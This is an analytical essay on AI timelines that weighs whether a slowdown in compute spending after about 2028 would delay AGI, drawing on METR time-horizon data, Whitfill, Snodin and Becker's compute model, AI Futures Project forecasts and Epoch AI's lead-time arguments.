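Nesov's 22 years are the time needed to repeat an increase in compute. They are also the time needed to repeat the progress of 2022 to 2028 only if algorithms contribute nothing, or if they slow down by the same factor as compute. Otherwise, algorithmic progress has to be added to both periods:

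| Algorithmic progress per year | OOMs gained, 2022–2028 | Years to repeat on flat budgets | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 22.6 | 2050 |
| 1.3-fold | 4.0 | 15.2 | 2043 |
| 3-fold | 6.2 | 9.9 | 2038 |

At the usual estimate of threefold progress a year, the wait is therefore about ten years. Nesov thinks that estimate is misleading over long periods, because most algorithmic gains do not compound. In his analogy, a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after does not end up with a thousand times as much fruit. For example, a technique that improves the data for small models may do nothing for larger ones. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* cites a direct comparison between the original transformer, the design behind modern language models, and an improved version from about six years later. The newer design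 needed a fifth of the compute, which works out at 1.3-fold progress a year.

The comparison leaves out mixture of experts, which cuts the compute needed by another factor of three to six. If the savings multiply, estimated progress rises to between 1.6-fold and 1.8-fold a year. The comparison also leaves out gains from post-training, which have been large since 2024. In reply to Nesov, one critic pointed out that many improvements, including the transformer itself, kept their advantage as models grew. Another cited measurements of roughly fourfold yearly gains that had compounded for about three years. Nesov's objection is a good reason not to extend threefold progress to 2050, but it does not justify leaving out algorithmic progress.

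Slow progress after 2030 matters only if the necessary capability is still out of reach by then. Nesov has put the chance of AGI at about 10% a year from 2027 to 2032, notably lower from 2032 to 2038 and lower again after that, with a median of 2032 or 2033. A long wait therefore falls in the half of his forecast after the median. Others have shortened their forecasts more recently, many in response to a METR report on AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) collected these revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, along with the views of many who remain sceptical.

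## The view that capabilities slow in proportion to compute

In the worked cases above, most of the delay depends on whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute. In November 2025, Parker Whitfill of MIT, the independent researcher Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of METR argued on economic grounds that it would. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumes that researchers need compute to test ideas and that good ideas may get harder to find over time. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute, measured in orders of magnitude a year, eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress and the growth rate of time horizons.

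### From compute to time horizons

One equation connects a model's time horizon to its effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here Y is the time horizon in minutes at 50% reliability, C is training compute in FLOP, and A is the accumulated gain from better algorithms. F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. At this stage the three researchers assume only that F is smooth.

Another equation describes how algorithms improve:

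dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises over time t, in years, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is experiment compute. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly experiment compute affects the speed of discovery. If λ is 1, doubling experiment compute doubles that speed. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both exponents are positive. Economists have used equations of this kind since the 1990s to model research in whole economies.

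Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiment compute raises the growth rate, while past improvements lower it. When algorithms improve very quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows. When they improve slowly, E^λ gets ahead and progress speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where the two rise equally fast:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

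Growth here is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimate λ ÷ β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that ratio, algorithms improve about 3.7-fold a year when experiment compute grows fourfold a year, and about 1.4-fold when it grows 1.4-fold.

The last step is to put this result into the horizon equation. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate as research compute, their sum, then:

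growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Here γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute when algorithms stay the same. The 1 in the brackets represents larger training runs, and λ ÷ β represents better algorithms from more experiments.

The growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute only if γ is constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that it is because OpenAI's research compute and the horizons of its models each grew exponentially at a steady rate between 2018 and 2025, which would not have happened in this model if γ had been changing. A constant γ makes F a *power law*, a function in which multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. They estimate that γ is 0.454. Ten times the effective compute would then make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon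 would take 4.6 times the effective compute.

The inference is weaker than the algebra makes it look. Many things grew exponentially at OpenAI in those years, including its staff, and any of them would fit a steady trend in horizons. The compute series is also uncertain, because the researchers built it from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates of its spending, then converted dollars to FLOP by guessing which chips the company used, what they cost and how efficiently it ran them.

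The algorithm equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, so adding a million AI researchers would change nothing in it unless they also had more experiment compute. The three researchers who built the model state that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, and that the model is accurate only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins. They chose the assumption because they found it plausible and it simplified the mathematics.

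### A test on two families of models

To test whether F is a power law, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size, and therefore in training compute, but were trained with the same methods. If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon plotted against the logarithm of training compute should form a straight line for each family, with the same slope in both. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on standard benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

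The researchers fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not (an R-squared of 0.906). The trend flattened slightly for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters varied far more than it probably does among frontier models. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same accuracy at predicting text, which raised R-squared to 0.949.

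That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and some flattening remained after the adjustment. The researchers do not consider it decisive. Both families date from 2024, when even OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of only 39 minutes, so the test provides little evidence about tasks that take a person days.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single power law cannot describe both ranges, and a slope fitted to data that includes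 the easier range will lead to overestimates of progress on longer tasks.

The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, which is the disputed premise. Even if F is a power law, algorithms might keep improving regardless of compute growth, and horizon growth would then slow much less.

In the same data, horizons have grown faster than compute alone can explain at the measured γ. The researchers attribute the remainder to algorithmic progress, which they estimate at 3.5-fold a year, including gains from post-training. This estimate is close to independent measurements, but its 95% confidence interval is very wide, at roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

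### The forecast from OpenAI's budgets

For a forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do not need separate values for γ, λ and β. They need only the past ratio between the two growth rates:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

They estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which the technology publication The Information reported in September 2025. For later years they kept the 2029–2030 growth rate, and they assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows.

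AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. A one-week horizon is delayed by only about two years, but a one-month horizon at 80% reliability is delayed by seven.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. Requiring higher reliability makes a milestone harder, just as requiring longer tasks does, because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is a fifth as long, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does. Those doublings take 16 months if horizons double every seven months, but more than four and a half years if each doubling takes two years.

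This scenario is a milder slowdown than one in which compute grows only as fast as hardware improves. OpenAI planned to keep raising its spending at close to the old pace for about three more years, so its compute would keep growing through larger budgets as well as better chips.

### What the formula implies at 1.4-fold growth

OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so the ratio in the formula is about 1. If compute grows 1.4-fold a year, horizons do too, and they double about every 25 months instead of every seven months. Using the estimated values of γ and λ ÷ β gives a similar doubling time of 28 months. If compute grows 1.49-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of hardware improvement, a ratio of 1 gives a doubling time of 21 months.

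These figures describe the long run. When budgets stop rising, experiment compute does not fall, so researchers keep finding improvements at about the same speed until the easier ideas run out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ignore this delay because they estimate that half of the adjustment takes only months when compute grows as fast as it does now. But the delay is inversely proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute, so it would be about four times as long at 1.4-fold growth as at fourfold growth.

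In the earlier example, algorithms improved threefold a year before the slowdown. If λ is 1, they would still improve 1.8-fold a year after one year and 1.5-fold after two, eventually slowing to 1.3-fold. Over the whole adjustment, developers would gain an extra half an OOM, about as much as one year of algorithmic progress at the old rate. At the slow pace that follows, that much progress would take nearly two years, so the milestone 6 OOMs away would arrive in late 2041 instead of 2043.

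Including human researchers also softens the slowdown. In an appendix, the three researchers let algorithmic progress depend on both labour and experiment compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

L is research labour, and α (alpha) is its share of the combined input, which the researchers set at 0.67. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, halving compute growth reduces the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The researchers conclude that labour changes their predictions little.

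Labour matters more in a deeper slowdown. With the same values, reducing compute growth from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year slows horizon growth by about 65%, compared with 76% in the version without labour. Staff growth would then account for 40% of the remaining horizon growth. A company that could not afford more chips might not be able to keep hiring so fast, but AI systems could add to its research labour without adding to its staff. In this version of the model, effective labour would have to grow about fourteenfold a year to cancel the slowdown, if labour can replace compute as easily as the equation assumes.

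Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays. When the researchers fitted a curve that could bend to the Llama and Qwen data, it flattened as compute rose and fitted slightly better than the straight line, with an R-squared of 0.972. With that curve and OpenAI's projected budgets, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. Each further doubling of the horizon takes more effective compute than the last, so more of the required growth in compute comes after the slowdown. If returns instead increase, because the horizon becomes easier to extend once a model has learned to plan and correct its mistakes, the original forecast overstates the delays.

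### Horizons that double every 3.6 months

Horizons have since grown much faster than the trend behind the model. According to METR's November 20 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), horizons now double about every 3.6 months. This is tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old pace. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. At the current pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon in less than a year, well before OpenAI's projected slowdown.

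The speed-up was already visible in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The new figure is equivalent to a doubling time of 110 days.

Measurement errors are unlikely to explain a change of this size. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could differ. The easy stretch that Fithian found cannot explain the recent pace either, because frontier models had passed it by the end of 2024.

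The lengths of the horizons are much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At today's pace, a shift that large equals about four months of progress. If horizons doubled every 25 months, it would equal two and a half years, so forecasts that assume flat budgets depend much more on exactly how capable AI is now.

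METR's results may not represent how well models do at work that requires more judgement. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for most of METR's tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two exercises in METR's update that required more judgement. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

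*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Everyday work includes badly specified and perhaps impossible tasks, which would produce some gap but would not obviously explain the slower growth. The recent acceleration may therefore be confined to work that is easy to check. The model has the same limitation because it also forecasts horizons on METR's tasks.

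### Whether compute growth explains the speed-up

If horizons always grow in proportion to compute, research compute must have been growing about tenfold a year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. If the earlier seven-month doublings came from compute growing fourfold a year, the required growth rises to fifteenfold a year.

No public estimate is that high. OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the share used for research fell. Anthropic's spending on compute grew fourfold, which means its compute grew roughly sixfold once better chips are included. Even if Anthropic alone determined the rate of progress and its research compute grew as fast as its total, that growth would account for only a third to a half of the speed-up.

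A single large increase in model size could have sped up progress temporarily. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested this explanation for an earlier jump in Anthropic's results. The company's Mythos model cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large. An increase like that brings future gains forward, but the company cannot repeat it with every new model.

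METR has since looked at Anthropic's internal data, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company has been improving its models at about twice its previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

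If training compute kept growing at its old rate, any speedup in overall progress would have to come from algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. In the compute-only model, sustaining that would require experiment compute to grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast in orders of magnitude, or 32-fold to 64-fold a year instead of fourfold. That is implausible, although a one-off shift of chips towards experiments could speed up progress for some months.

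Such a shift may have happened. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR's finding concerns training compute. Researchers who produce more ideas also need more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which labour contributes 55% of software progress and research compute 45%. If AI made researchers several times as productive, and Anthropic increased its research compute by the same factor, AI's share of the acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and does not measure it. If extra chips were scarce or expensive, Anthropic would have added fewer, and AI's share would be larger.

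### What is left of proportionality

The available figures suggest that compute growth explains some of the recent acceleration, but probably less than half. A slowdown in compute growth could still slow horizon growth proportionally, but the ratio of about 1 that held until 2025 no longer holds.

New training methods may have raised the ratio. According to Epoch AI, several measures of AI capability began improving faster around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. If the change is permanent and compute has been growing fourfold a year, slowing that growth to 1.4-fold would lengthen each doubling from 3.6 months to about 15 months.

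The following table shows how long AI would take to reach two milestones from a 27-hour horizon if budgets stopped rising immediately.

| Target horizon | Current pace continues (3.6 months per doubling) | Hardware-rate growth, recent ratio (15 months) | Hardware-rate growth, ratio of 2018–2025 (25 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 10 months | 3.2 years | 5.4 years |
| One working year | 1.9 years | 7.7 years | 12.8 years |

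The recent ratio may not last. Developers were able to increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than their total compute because it started from a small base. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of research compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. The doubling time under hardware-rate growth might then lengthen from 15 months back towards 25.

Returns could also increase. Todd suggested that models may be learning general skills for carrying out long tasks, which would make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last. In that case, F is not a power law, and the delays in both columns for hardware-rate growth are too long for the longest tasks.

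If AI research labour is responsible, the algorithm equation is incomplete. Slower growth in compute would still hold back progress, but by less than the equation implies, and by less each year if AI kept getting better at research. Davidson thinks a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck. Taken literally, an equation in which only experiment compute matters is such a claim. Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, when AI produces ideas far faster than a fixed stock of chips can test them.

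## The view that AI takes over AI research before compute slows

If AI takes over AI research while labs are still adding chips quickly, budgets that level off a few years later may hardly change the date of AGI, because AI would already have made much of the progress needed to reach it. The AI Futures Project makes this case in the most detail. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over a leading lab's research during 2027.

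The group does think compute matters. It has run its forecasting model with all growth in compute stopped, using the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters. At the time, his settings gave 2030 as the arrival year for an Automated Coder.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder | Further time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | early 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
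| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

Stopping compute growth in 2027 lengthens the wait for an Automated Coder from three years to twelve, while stopping it in 2029 adds only one year. The later stop has less effect because less progress remains to be made by then, and a compute shortage takes time to have its full effect. The group attributes roughly 70% of the growth in research effort to experiment compute, so if compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would eventually slow to about 30% of the rate it would otherwise have had.

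Both cases are harsher than hardware-rate growth, but they show that the argument that a slowdown comes too late to matter holds only for milestones AI has reached, or nearly reached, when the slowdown begins. Stopping growth in 2029 barely affects the Automated Coder, but it moves superintelligence from mid-2031 to early 2035.

### From compute to progress

The group released the AI Futures Model in December 2025, with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper on time horizons, summarised its equations in the discussion that followed. Like the models in earlier sections, it measures progress in effective compute, but it explains the gain from algorithms differently:

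research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × research effort

As before, A is the accumulated gain from algorithms and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model, discovery depends on coding labour and the quality of researchers' judgement as well as experiment compute, which is the only driver in the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

*Experiment throughput* is the rate at which a lab can run experiments, which require both chips and code. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the coding tasks, and the lab moves its human programmers to the rest, which still limit how fast the work goes. With the default settings, the lab's coding labour rises only 2.8-fold if AI can do half of the tasks instantly and for free, and 32-fold if it can do nine tenths of them that way.

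More coders also get in each other's way, so the model takes the square root of that figure. A hundred times as many coders then achieve as much as the original team working ten times as fast. Faster coding is also of limited use without chips to run the experiments. In the median case, even unlimited coding labour multiplies research effort by at most about 15, although the group's 90% interval for this kind of limit runs from 2 to 201.

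*Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. By default, the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the human researchers whose taste it surpasses. A lab with a fixed number of chips can therefore speed up its research by choosing better experiments.

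The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original version used time horizons only to make this estimate, by extending METR's trend until it reached a length that the forecaster considered sufficient.

After AI has taken over all the research, better algorithms improve its taste, and better taste leads to better algorithms. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even without more chips or coding labour. This happened in 38% of simulations with the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters. With his median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. In some simulations, the acceleration dies out and AI needs further increases in compute to reach superintelligence.

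### The assumed growth of compute

The model takes forecasts of compute and staff as inputs. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, as chip efficiency improved 1.35-fold a year and chip production rose 1.65-fold. The leading company's share of that stock would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold.

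Dean already expected a slowdown after that. Shortages of specialised memory and packaging would limit chip production until 2027, and then the supply of wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, would limit production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, the total computing power of each year's new chips would grow about 1.7-fold a year, not far above the hardware rate.

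So far, both the world's stock of computing power and the industry's investment have grown faster than Dean projected.

The AI Futures Model projects that experiment compute at a leading lab will grow about threefold a year at first, but only about twofold a year by 2030 if AGI has not arrived. It also projects that growth in the lab's human workforce will slow from about twofold to 1.5-fold a year. If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, twofold compute growth would still require budgets to rise by about a third a year. The model's standard forecasts therefore include a slowdown, but a milder one than if compute grew only as fast as hardware improves.

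### What slower compute growth did to the 2025 forecast

The December 2025 model gave a much later date for full coding automation than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Both dates are for a Superhuman Coder, an earlier and more demanding version of the Automated Coder. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year change:

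| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute | 1 year |
| Other new estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

In the old model, labour was the only input to algorithmic progress, so a chip shortage could not slow that progress. Correcting this added as much delay as lowering the projected growth of compute and staff. The group did not separate the effects of compute and staff, so slower compute growth on its own probably added less than a year of delay.

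The largest change concerned automation. The old model had not properly accounted for ideas getting harder to find, and it had overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the early stages, partly because of a bug. With these changes, the group expected compute growth to slow before AI had automated coding, which weakened its argument that the slowdown would come too late.

### The forecasts move back to 2027

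During 2026 the group reversed most of that shift. The table below shows the forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder after they adjusted the model's results using their own judgement.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Change to projected compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | slower growth than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none reported |
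| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | none |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) attributed the change to faster progress in coding. METR had revised its time horizons, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. None of the reasons they listed concerned the supply of compute.

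The August forecast relied less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would be enough to replace a lab's programmers. The group added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was twofold and would have to reach 20-fold for an Automated Coder. The gain above normal speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

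All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. But the evidence on uplift was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25-fold to 4-fold in seven months, while METR had measured only 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold in a study and thought those figures were too low. The projections of compute and staff had not changed since December. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, called them somewhat rough and had come to expect more investment in AI than they implied.

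The biggest revision came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

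Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Now everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, which they defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

They compared several ways of estimating the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
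|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that workers report | mid-2028 |

The February date comes from the existing model, without a new projection of compute. It is also the least reliable of these dates, because the authors kept only simulations that had a very low probability under their model, and those are informative only if the model's structure is right. When they also required AI to have sped up progress 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date became later. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

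The other dates in the table come from simpler extrapolations that don't include further acceleration from automation. If METR is right about Anthropic, those dates may be too late. However, much of the evidence comes from a single company, so the agreement between the methods is weaker support than it appears.

The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August the group clarified that it was forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible, for example without government intervention. The forecasts therefore don't account for a treaty or an agreement between labs to limit training, but the compute projection is meant to allow for ordinary limits on investment, chips and power.

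### When the slowdown would still matter

How much a later slowdown matters depends on how much probability a forecaster gives to late dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published the full range of their August forecasts for an Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
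| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If budgets levelled off at the end of 2029, the slowdown could affect only slightly more than a tenth of Kokotajlo's probability, but half of Lifland's. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. The forecast timelines shortened in November, but a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028 leaves at least a 35% chance that it arrives later or never.

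Many of the late dates come from cases where automation stalls. Lifland worried that labs might run short of good training data, which the model does not represent separately. Halstead suggested that AI might become technically able to do the coding before labs could trust its judgement and honesty, which could slow the growth of uplift. In such cases, labs would still need more compute or new ideas when budgets stopped rising, and the long delays calculated in earlier sections would apply.

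A slowdown could also affect the period after AI automates coding. In the December model, the median simulation took about five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected 1.5 and 2 years, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. If AI can speed up chip production, compute that grows only as fast as hardware improves will also grow faster.

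The group expects compute to matter even as AI research speeds up. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example starts at 64%, so the limit would remove about three quarters of its compute for capabilities research. Flat budgets would leave a lab with all the chips it already had, so they should cause a shorter delay if an explosion were about to begin.

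### Doubts about the model

The group acknowledges that many of the model's settings are intuitive guesses. In December 2025, Kokotajlo trusted the model more on when AI would automate research than on what would happen afterward. Lifland set his median a year and a half later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. In November, however, AI appeared to be speeding up research much sooner than the model had predicted.

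Some of the model's simplifications would distort its estimate of a slowdown. Kwa pointed out that it divides compute between training, experiments and running AI coders in fixed proportions. A lab with a flat budget could move chips to where they were most useful, so the model may overstate the delay. Kwa also questioned whether its equations still hold for extreme amounts of labour, since superhuman researchers might learn to run each experiment with less compute.

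Another critic argued that the model treats research taste too much like general intelligence. On this view, researchers develop taste by seeing experimental results, and their taste becomes less useful as research moves into unfamiliar areas. If so, AI researchers with few chips would test fewer ideas and learn more slowly which ideas are worth testing, and the model would understate the delay.

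A more basic objection in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* was that elapsed time often predicts technological progress better than investment does. For computer chips up to 2010, elapsed time was a slightly better predictor than cumulative investment. If the same were true of AI, a moderate slowdown in compute growth might hardly affect AI progress.

A 2013 study of 62 technologies found that cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two were almost equally good predictors because production usually grew exponentially, so few historical cases show what happens when that growth stops.

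Outside critics have also questioned the evidence behind the November forecast. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the point about Anthropic's growing experiment compute and questions how much AI speeds up researchers. To explain the acceleration by AI's help alone, Tadepalli had to assume that AI made researchers about seven times as fast. At that speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI models.

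OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar choice, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep using frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, although OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do. If Tadepalli is right, more of recent progress depends on growth in compute, and a slowdown in that growth would slow progress more than the November forecast suggests.

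Mowshowitz, who largely accepts the evidence of acceleration, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development. If he is right, AI would probably still take over AI research before a compute slowdown that began in 2029.

Tadepalli's other main objection is that AI could automate AI research before budgets level off and still be years away from AGI. METR's evidence is about AI research, where models can get quick feedback from experiments, and it does not show that an AI system that excels there would soon match experts in every other field. To match them, AI might first need data that labs can collect only slowly, such as the results of work in other professions.

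## When spending on compute would stop rising fast

Whether AI can automate AI research before a slowdown depends on when it becomes capable of doing so and when spending on compute stops rising fast. The AI Futures Project's forecasts mainly concern the first date. A forecast needs the second date as much as the distance to AGI, and two arguments from Epoch AI help to estimate it. One is based on how long large projects take to build, and the other on how many of the world's chips the leading labs already use.

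### Bigger projects take longer

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because each expansion takes longer than the last. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase made all at once would earn, and an overestimate on that scale would be extremely costly. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to expand in steps of about tenfold and to check what each step earns before paying for the next.

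How long they have to wait depends on the *lead time*, which runs from planning a project to deploying the resulting AI model. Lead times grow with scale because larger projects run into slower kinds of construction:

| What the lab has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
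| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. But each tenfold increase in spending adds roughly a year to lead times, which would delay the cluster to around 2035.

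The delay reaches five years, even though spending grows by less than two OOMs, because the extra time accumulates. Suppose each 2.2-fold increase is one round of investment and the first round takes a year. Since 2.2-fold is about a third of an OOM, each later round takes four months longer than the one before. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion then takes a little over five rounds, or about nine years, which gives late 2034. Edelman and Ho allowed that lead times might grow only half as fast, in which case the same calculation gives late 2032.

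So far, spending has grown faster than even their trend without delays. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The estimates of construction time were about right, since Epoch AI now puts the time to build a gigawatt data center at 2.1 years. But investors did not wait for results. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders provided much of the money before its revenue rose sharply. Its partners also arranged five data centers with several developers, so all five could be built at the same time.

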